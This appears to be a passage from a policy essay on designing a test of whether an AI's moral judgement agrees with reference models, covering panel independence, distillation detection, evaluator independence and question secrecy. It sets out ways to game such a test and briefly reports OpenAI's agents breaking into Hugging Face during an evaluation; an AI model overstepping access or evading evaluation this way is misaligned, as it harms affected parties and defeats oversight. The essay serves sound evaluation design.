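Family weighting could reverse an answer in the 200-question test. Suppose three of the five reference models descend from one base model and label an action permissible, while the other two come from separate families and label it wrong. A simple count gives 3–2 for "permissible", but if each family has one vote, the result is 2–1 for "wrong".

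Language models can have several parents, so a family tree oversimplifies their history. Climate models also mix components from different sources, so Kuma and colleagues traced their ancestry through the atmospheric component, which causes most of the uncertainty about climate sensitivity. A moral test might similarly trace ancestry through value training, although that would be a judgement call. Weighting models by family could also penalize them for sharing a good ancestor, a concern Kuma and colleagues raise about climate code. They cite a study of water-flow models in which outputs alone did not reveal the complete ancestry, which is a reason to require records of ancestry as well as answers.

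### Candidates that learn from the reference models

A developer could pass the test by distilling the reference models into the candidate. Suppose the developer trains the candidate on thousands of their moral answers until it matches their majority answer on 80% of new hard questions. In the version of the 200-question test with 50 hard questions, the candidate needs to match 30 of those. It would match 40 on average and pass more than 99.9% of the time. Keeping the questions secret would not help, because what the candidate has learned about how the reference models answer also applies to questions it has never seen.

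Researchers have made some progress on identifying the teacher a model was distilled from. Rawat and colleagues measure how much better a suspect model predicts a possible teacher's text than an earlier version of the suspect does. The likely teacher is the one whose text the suspect has improved most at predicting. The method identified the teacher almost perfectly for 19 students that the researchers had distilled, and in a separate trial 32 training examples were enough. It also identified the right teacher for all seven public models with a known teacher.

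That success depends on conditions that a moral test may not meet. When the researchers had only the teacher's final answers, without its reasoning, the method failed to identify the teacher. It was also harder to tell whether a model had been distilled at all than to pick out a known teacher. Accuracy was 83% when the researchers set the detection threshold using other students of the same teachers, and 61% for teachers they had not used to set it. The method also assumes a single teacher at the last stage of training, but a developer could easily use several.

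Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, train some comparison models on the teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then check which group the suspect model resembles. Their test detected every distilled model at a 2% significance level, but they tried it with only one teacher and one kind of student.

All of this work comes from disputes about copying and ownership, not from moral agreement tests. *Stemma* (2026), a test of whether two models are related, also assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade it. A developer with moral authority at stake would have good reason to adapt its model in this way.

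It is safer to prevent the candidate from copying the reference models, which an evaluator could do by keeping their weights and outputs private until the developer has handed over the final version of the candidate. Unreleased models would be best, because a public model's answers may already be in the candidate's training data. Training five good models just for a test would be expensive, but an evaluator might borrow new models shortly before their release. Reference developers could also mark any text that has to be shared. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose a model's words so that another model trained on them carries a detectable trace.

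Sealing doesn't help if the reference models learned from an earlier version of the candidate, or if they all learned from the same outside teacher. The rule would also have to make developers disclose each model's lineage to the evaluator, including its teachers and annotation contractors. It should require them to keep a copy of each model from before each training stage, because Rawat and colleagues' method needs an earlier version for comparison. Disclosure relies on honesty, but lying is riskier for a developer than saying nothing if the evaluator can check the declaration against stored copies.

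### Training models to reason differently

Models with separate ancestors may still reason in the same way. Under Carl Shulman's plan, as Bentham's Bulldog reports it, developers would deliberately make several superintelligent AIs reason differently by training them under different epistemic constitutions, which are sets of rules for forming beliefs. One AI might be trained to trust intuitions about particular cases, and another to trust general principles or simple theories. The constitutions could also differ in how they extend lessons from empirical subjects to subjects that nobody can test.

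The developers would then compare the AIs on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, and ask the most successful ones philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the views of several successful AIs, so that the peculiarities of one constitution don't determine the result.

He also gives the main objection, which is that reasoning well about checkable questions may differ from reasoning well about ethics. Success in science may come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. An AI could then excel at forecasting and still reason carefully from bad moral intuitions. Redwood Research similarly holds that AIs need good judgement in areas with little or no feedback, in addition to general capability.

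Bentham's Bulldog replies that training may also produce accurate intuitions, since a superintelligence would presumably lack common human biases such as neglecting the scale of a problem. He thinks the plan gets us about as close to the right answers as we can get. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter agrees that nobody will be sure of the answers but questions why this plan would get us closest.

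The plan could produce some evidence about this objection. If several constitutions do equally well on checkable questions but give different moral answers, doing well on those questions is not enough to settle ethics. If they give the same moral answers, training models with each constitution on two different collections of text would help show whether the reasoning or the text is responsible. If the moral answers change with the text but not with the constitution, the different rules of reasoning add little.

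An evaluator would also have to check that each model follows its constitution. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), which argues for explicit rules on how AIs form beliefs, discusses evidence that models rate identical arguments differently depending on who presents them. If a constitution requires a model to ignore the source of an argument, the evaluator can attribute the same argument to different people and see whether the model's rating changes.

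### Weak, perverse and token models

A rule that rewards difference also lets opponents block the test. A rival developer or a hostile government could offer a reference model tuned to disagree with the other models. If passing requires unanimity, one such model can prevent every pass. Under the majority rule in the 200-question test, it can change a reference answer only when the other four models split 2–2.

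But the majority rule also gives a token outsider almost no influence. Suppose a developer friendly to the candidate helps to choose four closely related models and one very different one. The panel looks more varied, but the outsider affects the result only when the other four split evenly. The evaluator could expose this by publishing how many of the 200 reference answers depended on the outsider's vote. If each model family had one vote, the outsider would have as much influence as the other four together. But two families could easily tie, so a panel needs at least three.

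Weak models are a problem because their random errors look like independence. Under the formula for the effective number of judges, four models with an error correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.4 independent ones. Adding a fifth that answers by flipping a coin lowers the average correlation across all ten pairs to 0.36. The formula then gives an effective number of about 2.0, so the panel appears to improve even though the new member has no moral judgement. Kuma and colleagues describe a similar risk in climate science, where weighting by diversity can give outliers too much influence.

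### Comparing admission rules

A competence floor would exclude the coin-flipper. To qualify, a model might have to reason correctly about logic and probability, understand complicated cases, and state opposing moral arguments in terms their supporters accept. The floor should not require conventional moral conclusions, because that would build agreement into the panel. On Forethought's podcast, Bentham's Bulldog discusses how selecting against moral outputs that seem "weird" to humans could lock in something mediocre. Even a floor without that requirement has a drawback, since more accurate models tend to share more errors.

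A minimum capability requirement would not exclude a capable model that someone has tuned to disagree. To discourage this, the evaluator could later compare the sealed version of the model with the version its developer releases to the public. Large differences on moral questions would suggest that the sealed version was tuned for the test.

Choosing the reference models by lot makes it harder for anyone to pick a friendly or hostile panel. The evaluator would draw them from all the models above the floor, after the developer had handed over the candidate. But a simple draw reproduces any imbalance in the pool. If 12 of 20 eligible models belong to one family, a random panel of five has a 70% chance of containing at least three of them. Drawing five families first and then one model from each avoids this if the lineage records are accurate.

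The evaluator could instead admit models only if their measured errors have a low correlation. This would catch similarities that the records miss. But the evaluator can measure errors only on questions with known answers, and a developer could add a few unusual mistakes on those questions to make a model look independent. A strict limit might also exclude most combinations of frontier models, given the high correlations found so far.

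Rare shared errors are even harder to measure. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two or more programs failed together about once in 800 cases, so a test of 200 cases would usually have revealed no shared failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures in software that must be extremely reliable. Models probably disagree and err more often on hard moral questions than those programs did on radar data, which makes shared errors easier to find, but a rare one about a very important decision could still go unnoticed.

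Combining these rules looks better than using any one alone. *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance* (Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues, 2020) takes a similar approach to climate models, weighting them by both performance and independence. For a moral test, the evaluator could apply the competence floor, sort the remaining models into families, draw families and then models by lot, and use error correlations as a final check. If the correlation was high, the evaluator would investigate and perhaps draw again, but a weak model would not be included just because its correlation was low.

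Nobody has tried this combination on a moral agreement test, and there may not be enough unrelated models to carry it out. The evaluator should therefore be allowed to declare that no valid panel exists. Otherwise, an evaluator under pressure to hold the test might fill the empty places with models related to those already on the panel.

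## Who should run the test, and who should pay them?

The evaluator in the 200-question test has a lot of discretion. It chooses the reference models, decides which of them count as separate families, and interprets the answers. Even though each question has only two possible answers, a model that has just considered both sides may say that an act is "usually wrong, though excusable here", and someone has to decide whether that means "wrong". Suppose that 172 of the candidate's answers clearly match the reference answers, 12 clearly don't, and 16 are ambiguous. An evaluator that counts eight of the 16 as matches gives the candidate 180 and a pass, while one that counts seven fails it. Both could defend their marking, so a developer with some say in who does the marking could get a pass without corrupting anyone.

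### Six parts of independence

An evaluator can be independent in one respect and not in another. The table lists six arrangements and a way a beneficiary could exploit each. Nobody has run this test, so these are inferences, but developers and evaluators already argue about the same arrangements in safety testing.

| Arrangement | How a beneficiary could use it to get a pass |
|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | Sound out several and hire the most lenient |
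| Who pays | Make the fee, or other business, depend on the result |
| Who can dismiss it | End the contract, or decline to renew it, when early marks look bad |
| What it may see | Withhold failed runs, lineage records or the staff who know about a problem |
| What it may publish | Announce the pass and keep the evaluator's doubts confidential |
| Where its staff work next | Let them see that a well-paid job may follow a friendly report |

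Who chooses the evaluator can matter even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose there are five evaluators, and each has a 20% chance of reading the ambiguous answers generously enough to pass a mediocre candidate. If a lottery assigns the evaluator, the candidate passes 20% of the time. If the developer can get an informal opinion from all five before hiring one, and their judgements are independent, it finds a lenient one 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

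### An experiment with pollution auditors

The most direct evidence on changing these arrangements comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they hire and pay. The rules included safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

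Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly chose 233 for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
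- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

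Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some plants that were under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulate pollution, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Auditors seem to have invented figures that would look compliant without attracting attention.

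Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new system, where someone other than the plant chose and paid them and checked their work. So the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

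About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by how the regulator punished violations. It rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it issued a closure warning or cut off utilities over 70% of the time. Honest reports changed behaviour where plants expected consequences. An agreement test would presumably work the same way, so an honest evaluator would achieve little if a developer could ignore a failing result.

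The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy started, which suggests that this part helped, but it began for every auditor in the new system at once. Some dishonesty also remained under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

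### What can an inspector recheck?

This system is hard to transfer to an agreement test because it relied on colleges measuring pollution again, and nobody can remeasure moral fitness that way. A second evaluator could still recount the matches, confirm that the model tested is the one the developer handed over, inspect the lineage records, and mark the ambiguous answers without seeing the first evaluator's marks. Since there would be few tests, the second evaluator could recheck all of them instead of a fifth. This would catch fraud and carelessness, but it wouldn't show that the models agreed for good reasons.

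The bonus for accuracy would be harder to copy. Auditors in Gujarat earned more by matching the colleges, which were measuring something real. If two moral evaluators earned more by matching each other's marks, each would do best by guessing what marks the other would give, and the safest guess is usually the conventional one. They would then agree for reasons that have little to do with being right, a problem the test already has with models.

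Bonuses could instead depend on whether the evaluator reports planted faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by the economist David Rahman in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the worker reports it. In an agreement test, a supervisory body could slip doctored transcripts in among the real ones, or submit a candidate that it had secretly distilled from the reference models. If one candidate and five reference models each answer 200 questions, they produce 1,200 transcripts. An evaluator that read only one in ten would have about a 35% chance of missing every doctored transcript if there were ten of them, and about a 4% chance if there were 30. Planted faults would measure diligence and willingness to report bad news. Every evaluator needs diligence, but these checks wouldn't measure moral judgement.

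### Who would fill the pool?

The researchers paid for the Gujarat pool with funds they had raised for the study. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a pool would work if the audited plants paid into it, which is the more likely arrangement for AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the problem is partly money and that evaluators need "a viable business model".

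One answer is for the evaluator to take no money from developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, doesn't accept compensation for its risk assessments, but it accepts access to models and tokens (in effect, free computing) from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. An agreement test needs a lot of computing, because every model has to consider arguments and objections on every question. A developer that supplied the computing could hinder the evaluator by restricting it, so a pooled fund should buy the computing as well as pay the staff.

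A levy on all large developers, at a rate set several years in advance, would prevent any one of them from punishing an evaluator for a failing result. It would work better for a reference test than for a mutual test, because in a mutual test all the developers gain from the same pass, so as a group they have much the same interests as a single paying client. Governments could pay instead, but they may benefit too. Mixing the funding sources and fixing the amounts early seems safer than looking for a donor with no stake in the result.

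Random assignment also depends on having enough evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, while only a handful of organisations can evaluate frontier models. Suppose five could run an agreement test, and a rule excludes any that do other business with the developer. The developer could then remove the strictest from the lottery by offering them contracts. Accredited evaluators would have to agree in advance to turn down such work, and the pool would have to pay them enough to do without it.

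Assignments should probably last longer than they did in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about a client, and learning how a frontier developer trains its models surely takes more than a few days. A fixed term of several years that only the supervisory body could end would also prevent the developer from dismissing the auditor.

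### Assurance levels and access

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out the most detailed independence rules for this industry, although their concern is safety and security, not moral authority. They want auditors to disclose all financial relationships with developers, and standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor. People who move between the industry and auditing, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", similar to the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, could withdraw accreditation. Several of the paper's many contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work, so they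 know its practical limits but also have an interest in there being more of it.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's own statements and looks at the company as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
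- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would take still less on trust. At the top level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

An agreement test seems to need the top level, AAL-4, because a developer could gain enormously from a pass, several ways to cheat involve hiding something, and a mistake might be hard to reverse. If AAL-4 is out of reach, the most an evaluator can honestly report today is that it found no deception with the access it had, which is rather weak grounds for giving an AI system moral authority.

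*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides evaluators' access into access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, an evaluator can only question the model and read its output. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each word. White-box access includes the model's internal activity and the ability to train it further. The paper combines these into three levels, from AL1 (black-box access and minimal information) to AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information).

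In a moral test, an evaluator with black-box access would see the 200 answers and perhaps the stated reasoning. Grey-box access could show that the model gave "wrong" a probability of 51% and "permissible" 49%, which the final answer conceals. With white-box access, the evaluator could look for signs that the model recognises the test, or see whether a little extra training reverses its answers. An agreement test is clearly a case where a decision to deploy a model depends on the evaluation, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL3 may suit such cases.

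Evaluators often get much less. Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for external evaluations, sets minimum operating conditions, including enough technical access to assess the characteristic being evaluated. That rule is sensible for hacking ability, where people know roughly what to look for, but nobody can yet say how much access is enough to assess moral judgement.

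More access also creates risks. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators could leak secrets or, if they work with several companies, carry know-how from one to another. They think controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and secure rooms can handle most of this. In an agreement test, the evaluator would also hold the secret questions, so leaks to the company would matter as well as leaks from it.

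### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have been giving evaluators more access since the summer of 2026, but mostly on the developers' terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to validate safety claims, guard against blind spots and build trust. But the contracts can be restrictive. METR (2026) opened its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by disclosing that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies approved which non-public information could appear.

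Evaluators working under such conditions don't always write favorable reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is some evidence that an unpaid evaluator with a reputation to protect will publish criticism of a company it works with, but it doesn't show what the evaluator would do if the company's claim to moral authority depended on the result.

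In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The outside researchers who investigated had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access".

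Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. It includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but its steps are voluntary, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Evaluators also have no uniform set of rules.

Anthropic had started to carry out its pledge by 15 October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions for matters such as customer data. METR can also say publicly what kind of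 material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Not all of Anthropic's evaluators have these rights. UA.News describes three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate. But it will directly pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

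OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their scope is narrower:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control.
- METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
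- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging system. If employees not on the approved list contact Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships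 with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

Apollo's publication terms are a compromise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI blogger thezvi welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise, partly because none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

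These arrangements suggest two kinds of influence that a ban on dismissal would not prevent. OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI until then, even if OpenAI never threatens to dismiss it. A company can also put pressure on the people who talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. In an agreement test, those employees might be the only people who know that a candidate learned from the reference models' answers.

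Evaluators may also become takeover targets. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Cooling-off periods for individual staff wouldn't cover an acquisition, so a rule for agreement tests should also restrict selling an evaluator to anyone who would benefit from the test.

All of these assessments deal with safety. None asks whether an AI's moral judgement is good enough for it to take over decisions.

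### What the Boeing 737 MAX suggests about insiders

An evaluator who works inside a company learns more than a visitor does, but may start to think like a colleague. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faced this problem with the Boeing 737 MAX. It has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees, who are still paid by the manufacturer, approve parts of the design on its behalf. Software on the 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. This software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

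A 2020 investigative report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives described Boeing employees with this delegated authority who knew important facts and didn't pass them on. One of those facts was that a Boeing pilot in a simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees with this authority, in which 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

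METR's staff at Anthropic are in a better position, because METR employs them and Anthropic can't promote or demote them. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Unlike those inspectors, the embedded AI evaluators so far have no regulator with legal powers behind them. The FAA had legal powers too, but they helped little when the people it relied on kept quiet.

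Daily contact could still affect an evaluator's judgement. Duflo and colleagues discuss earlier work suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more encouraging, because better incentives changed what the same audit firms reported. But the Gujarat auditors spent only about one day at a plant each season, so this finding may not apply to an evaluator who works on site for four months.

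It would make sense for one group to collect the evidence for an agreement test and another to judge it. A team embedded in the company could gather training records, failed runs and lineage data, which outsiders have little chance of finding. A second group, whose members have never worked at the company, would mark the answers and decide whether the candidate passes. To avoid repeating the FAA's mistake, the embedded team should send the original records along with its own summary, and the second group should be able to question employees directly.

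### Evaluators have moral views too

Even an evaluator with no financial conflict would have moral views that could affect the result. Suppose the candidate hesitates over whether to break a promise when doing so would make people slightly better off. An evaluator who thinks that only consequences matter may treat the hesitation as confusion, while one who thinks that promises are binding may see it as good judgement. An evaluator's views could also affect which questions they choose. Kirgis found that models differ in how seriously they treat disloyalty, so an evaluator who values loyalty and writes many questions about it would probably find less agreement than one who doesn't.

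Accountants have personal opinions as well, but accounting standards tell them what counts as profit. Moral evaluators have no such standard.

A mixed panel is the most familiar remedy. It might include some people who give priority to consequences, some to duties and some to character, along with religious and secular members from several countries, so that one member's slant has less effect on the marks. But someone has to decide which outlooks to include, and a beneficiary would lobby over that choice. Members with different labels may also share assumptions, perhaps because they all studied philosophy at similar universities. Choosing reference models raises the same problem, but with people there is no training data to inspect for shared influences.

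As a cheaper safeguard, each evaluator could record their own answers to the 200 questions before seeing any model's answers, and these could be published so that outsiders can check for bias. Suppose that for eight of the 16 ambiguous answers, a match would agree with the evaluator's own view, and for the other eight it would not. If the evaluator counts seven of the first group as matches but only one of the second, their views have probably influenced the marking. Four from each group would look much better. However, an evaluator who knew about the check could record false views.

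Disclosing a bias may do little good on its own. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help other people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and paid some advisers more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this gave more exaggerated advice, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. The bias in the study was financial, so the result may not carry over to moral views, but it is a reason to use disclosures when checking marks, not instead of checking them.

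The remaining option is to grade the reasoning and ignore the verdict, as Bentham's Bulldog proposes for his ladder of AI philosophers. But people tend to think arguments are better when they like the conclusions. Evaluators also disagree about what good moral reasoning is. One may penalise a model for relying on an intuition about a particular case, and another for following a theory to a conclusion that almost everyone finds repugnant.

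Pairing evaluators with opposing views would help show whether their marks reflect the argument or their own views. If a supporter of the conclusion gives the reasoning 8 out of 10 and an opponent gives it 7, the marks probably reflect the quality of the argument, whereas a 9 and a 3 would reflect the evaluators' own views. The supervisory body could also ask the model for its best argument on the other side and see whether the two marks reverse.

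Pairing doubles the work, and evaluators with 1,200 long transcripts to read will want to give some of them to AI graders, as the Hugging Face investigators did. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models that resemble them, so an AI grader related to the candidate could bias the scores even if every human on the panel was impartial. The rules for choosing reference models would have to apply to AI graders too.

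Of the three remedies, grading by opposing pairs does most to separate the quality of an answer from the marker's views, and recording evaluators' views would help the supervisory body choose the pairs. Neither would make the evaluators neutral, so they should report how much the result depends on their marking. In the example at the start, the candidate has 172 matches under the strictest marking and 188 under the most generous, and an honest evaluator would publish that range. A rule could require 180 matches even under the strictest marking, but developers might then train their models to leave out the qualifications that made the answers ambiguous, some of which would be the best evidence that a model had thought about the question.

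## How can the test questions be kept from the developer and the AI?

An honest evaluator can still pass the wrong candidate if the developer has already seen the questions. Suppose a candidate in the 200-question test matches the reference answer on 85% of questions that are new to it. Its expected score is 170, ten short of the pass mark. If the developer obtains some of the questions and trains the candidate to match on all of them, each one adds only 0.15 to the expected score, because the candidate already had an 85% chance of matching on it. The developer would therefore need about 67 leaked questions (10/0.15) to raise the expected score to the pass mark.

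| Leaked questions | Expected matches | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 3% |
| 20 | 173 | 8% |
| 40 | 176 | 22% |
| 67 | 180 | 56% |
| 100 | 185 | 93% |

These figures assume that the leaked questions are a random sample. A leak of hard questions does more damage. In the version of the test with 50 hard questions, leaking ten of them would raise a coin-flipping candidate's chance of passing from about 10% to 56%.

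An evaluator would have trouble detecting such a leak from the scores. Suppose a second custodian keeps 40 of the 200 questions safe, and 67 of the other 160 leak. The 85% candidate would then match on about 91% of the 160 questions and 85% of the 40 safe ones. With only 40 safe questions, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

### From writing to publication

Keeping the questions secret has to start with the people who write them. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems, has unusually strict rules for these writers. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), contributors supplied problems they had solved but not published. They agreed to discuss the problems with AI systems only under "zero data retention", where the provider promises not to keep the text. They also agreed not to work or consult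 for AI companies from March to September 2026.

The evaluator of a moral test could adopt the same rules and also collect more questions than the test needs. If the evaluator collects 400 questions and randomly picks 200 after the developer has handed over the candidate, about 134 of the 400 would have to leak for 67 leaked questions to appear in the test.

The evaluator can then seal the questions by publishing a cryptographic hash of each one. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, and changing a single comma produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string, or to find a second text that gives the same string. When the evaluator publishes the question, anyone can run the function again and check that the strings match. The evaluator should add random characters to each question before hashing it, because otherwise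 someone who suspected that the test included a particular famous dilemma could hash the likely wording and compare the results.

A matching hash proves that the evaluator didn't swap or reword a question after seeing the candidate's answers, which protects an honest developer as well as the public. It doesn't prove that the question stayed secret. The developer can also publish a hash of the candidate's weights, so an inspector can later confirm that the model receiving authority is the one that took the test.

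After a scored run, the evaluator should assume the questions are no longer secret. The developer can learn a little about them even from the score, which is one reason to limit attempts. The evaluator would immediately retire most of the questions and publish them with the models' answers and reasoning, holding back only those the next test needs.

### Sending a question can give it away

Most people outside a company use its models through its servers. The server has to receive a question in readable form before the model can answer it, so the company can store the question and its staff can read it later. A zero-data-retention contract forbids this, but an outside evaluator can't check whether the company complies. The company might also notice the test while it is running, since 200 moral dilemmas from one account are easy to spot, and send the questions to a different model or to a person.

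An agreement test increases the risk of a leak because the reference models have to answer the same questions. If six companies each have an independent 5% chance of leaking them, the chance that at least one does is 26%. An AI grader on a seventh company's servers would add to the risk.

First Proof ran its tests on its own cloud machines, but those machines called the AI models over the internet, so the developers' servers still received the problems. It dealt with this by working quickly, giving each system 24 hours, running the tests between 28 May and 1 June 2026, and publishing the problems on 10 June. A developer that kept a copy would have gained little, because First Proof didn't plan to reuse those problems in a formal test. The organisers had left ChatGPT 5.5 Pro out of their preliminary tests because it wasn't available with zero data retention, so it didn't receive the problems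 from them until the scored run.

Isolated hardware would close more of these routes. Each developer would give the evaluator a copy of its model's weights, and the evaluator would run the model on machines with no outside connection. The developer would never receive the questions or be able to substitute another model, and the candidate couldn't look anything up.

However, the weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a frontier model needs a lot of specialised equipment. One compromise is to leave the machines in the developer's building but let the evaluator control the network and wipe the storage afterwards. The evaluator would still depend on the developer's software to run the model, so it would have to check that the software wasn't saving the questions somewhere.

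### Keeping new questions as hard as the old ones

Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from a leak because a stolen question soon goes out of use. But the new questions may be easier or harder, so a score of 180 may not mean the same thing each year. Exam boards handle this by repeating some questions from one year to the next.

Suppose this year's set has 160 new questions and 40 from last year. Last year's candidate matched on 34 of the 40 shared questions and 136 of last year's other 160. This year's candidate matches on 34 of the shared questions and 128 of the new ones. Since the two candidates did equally well on the shared questions, the new questions are probably harder by about eight matches, and the evaluator would lower the pass mark from 180 to about 172. Exam boards use the same idea with many more test-takers and better statistics.

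The shared questions stay in use longest, so they are the most likely to leak. If this year's developer had obtained them, its candidate would match on all 40 and look stronger than last year's. The evaluator would then overestimate how hard the new questions are and lower the pass mark too far.

An evaluator could compare two question sets directly, without any shared questions, by storing several old models on isolated machines and having them answer both complete sets. This is possible because a frozen copy of a model, unlike a person taking an exam, remembers nothing from one session to the next. The reference models would have to stay the same, because a question is "hard" in an agreement test only if models often depart from the reference answer, and a new panel may give different reference answers.

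### FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified

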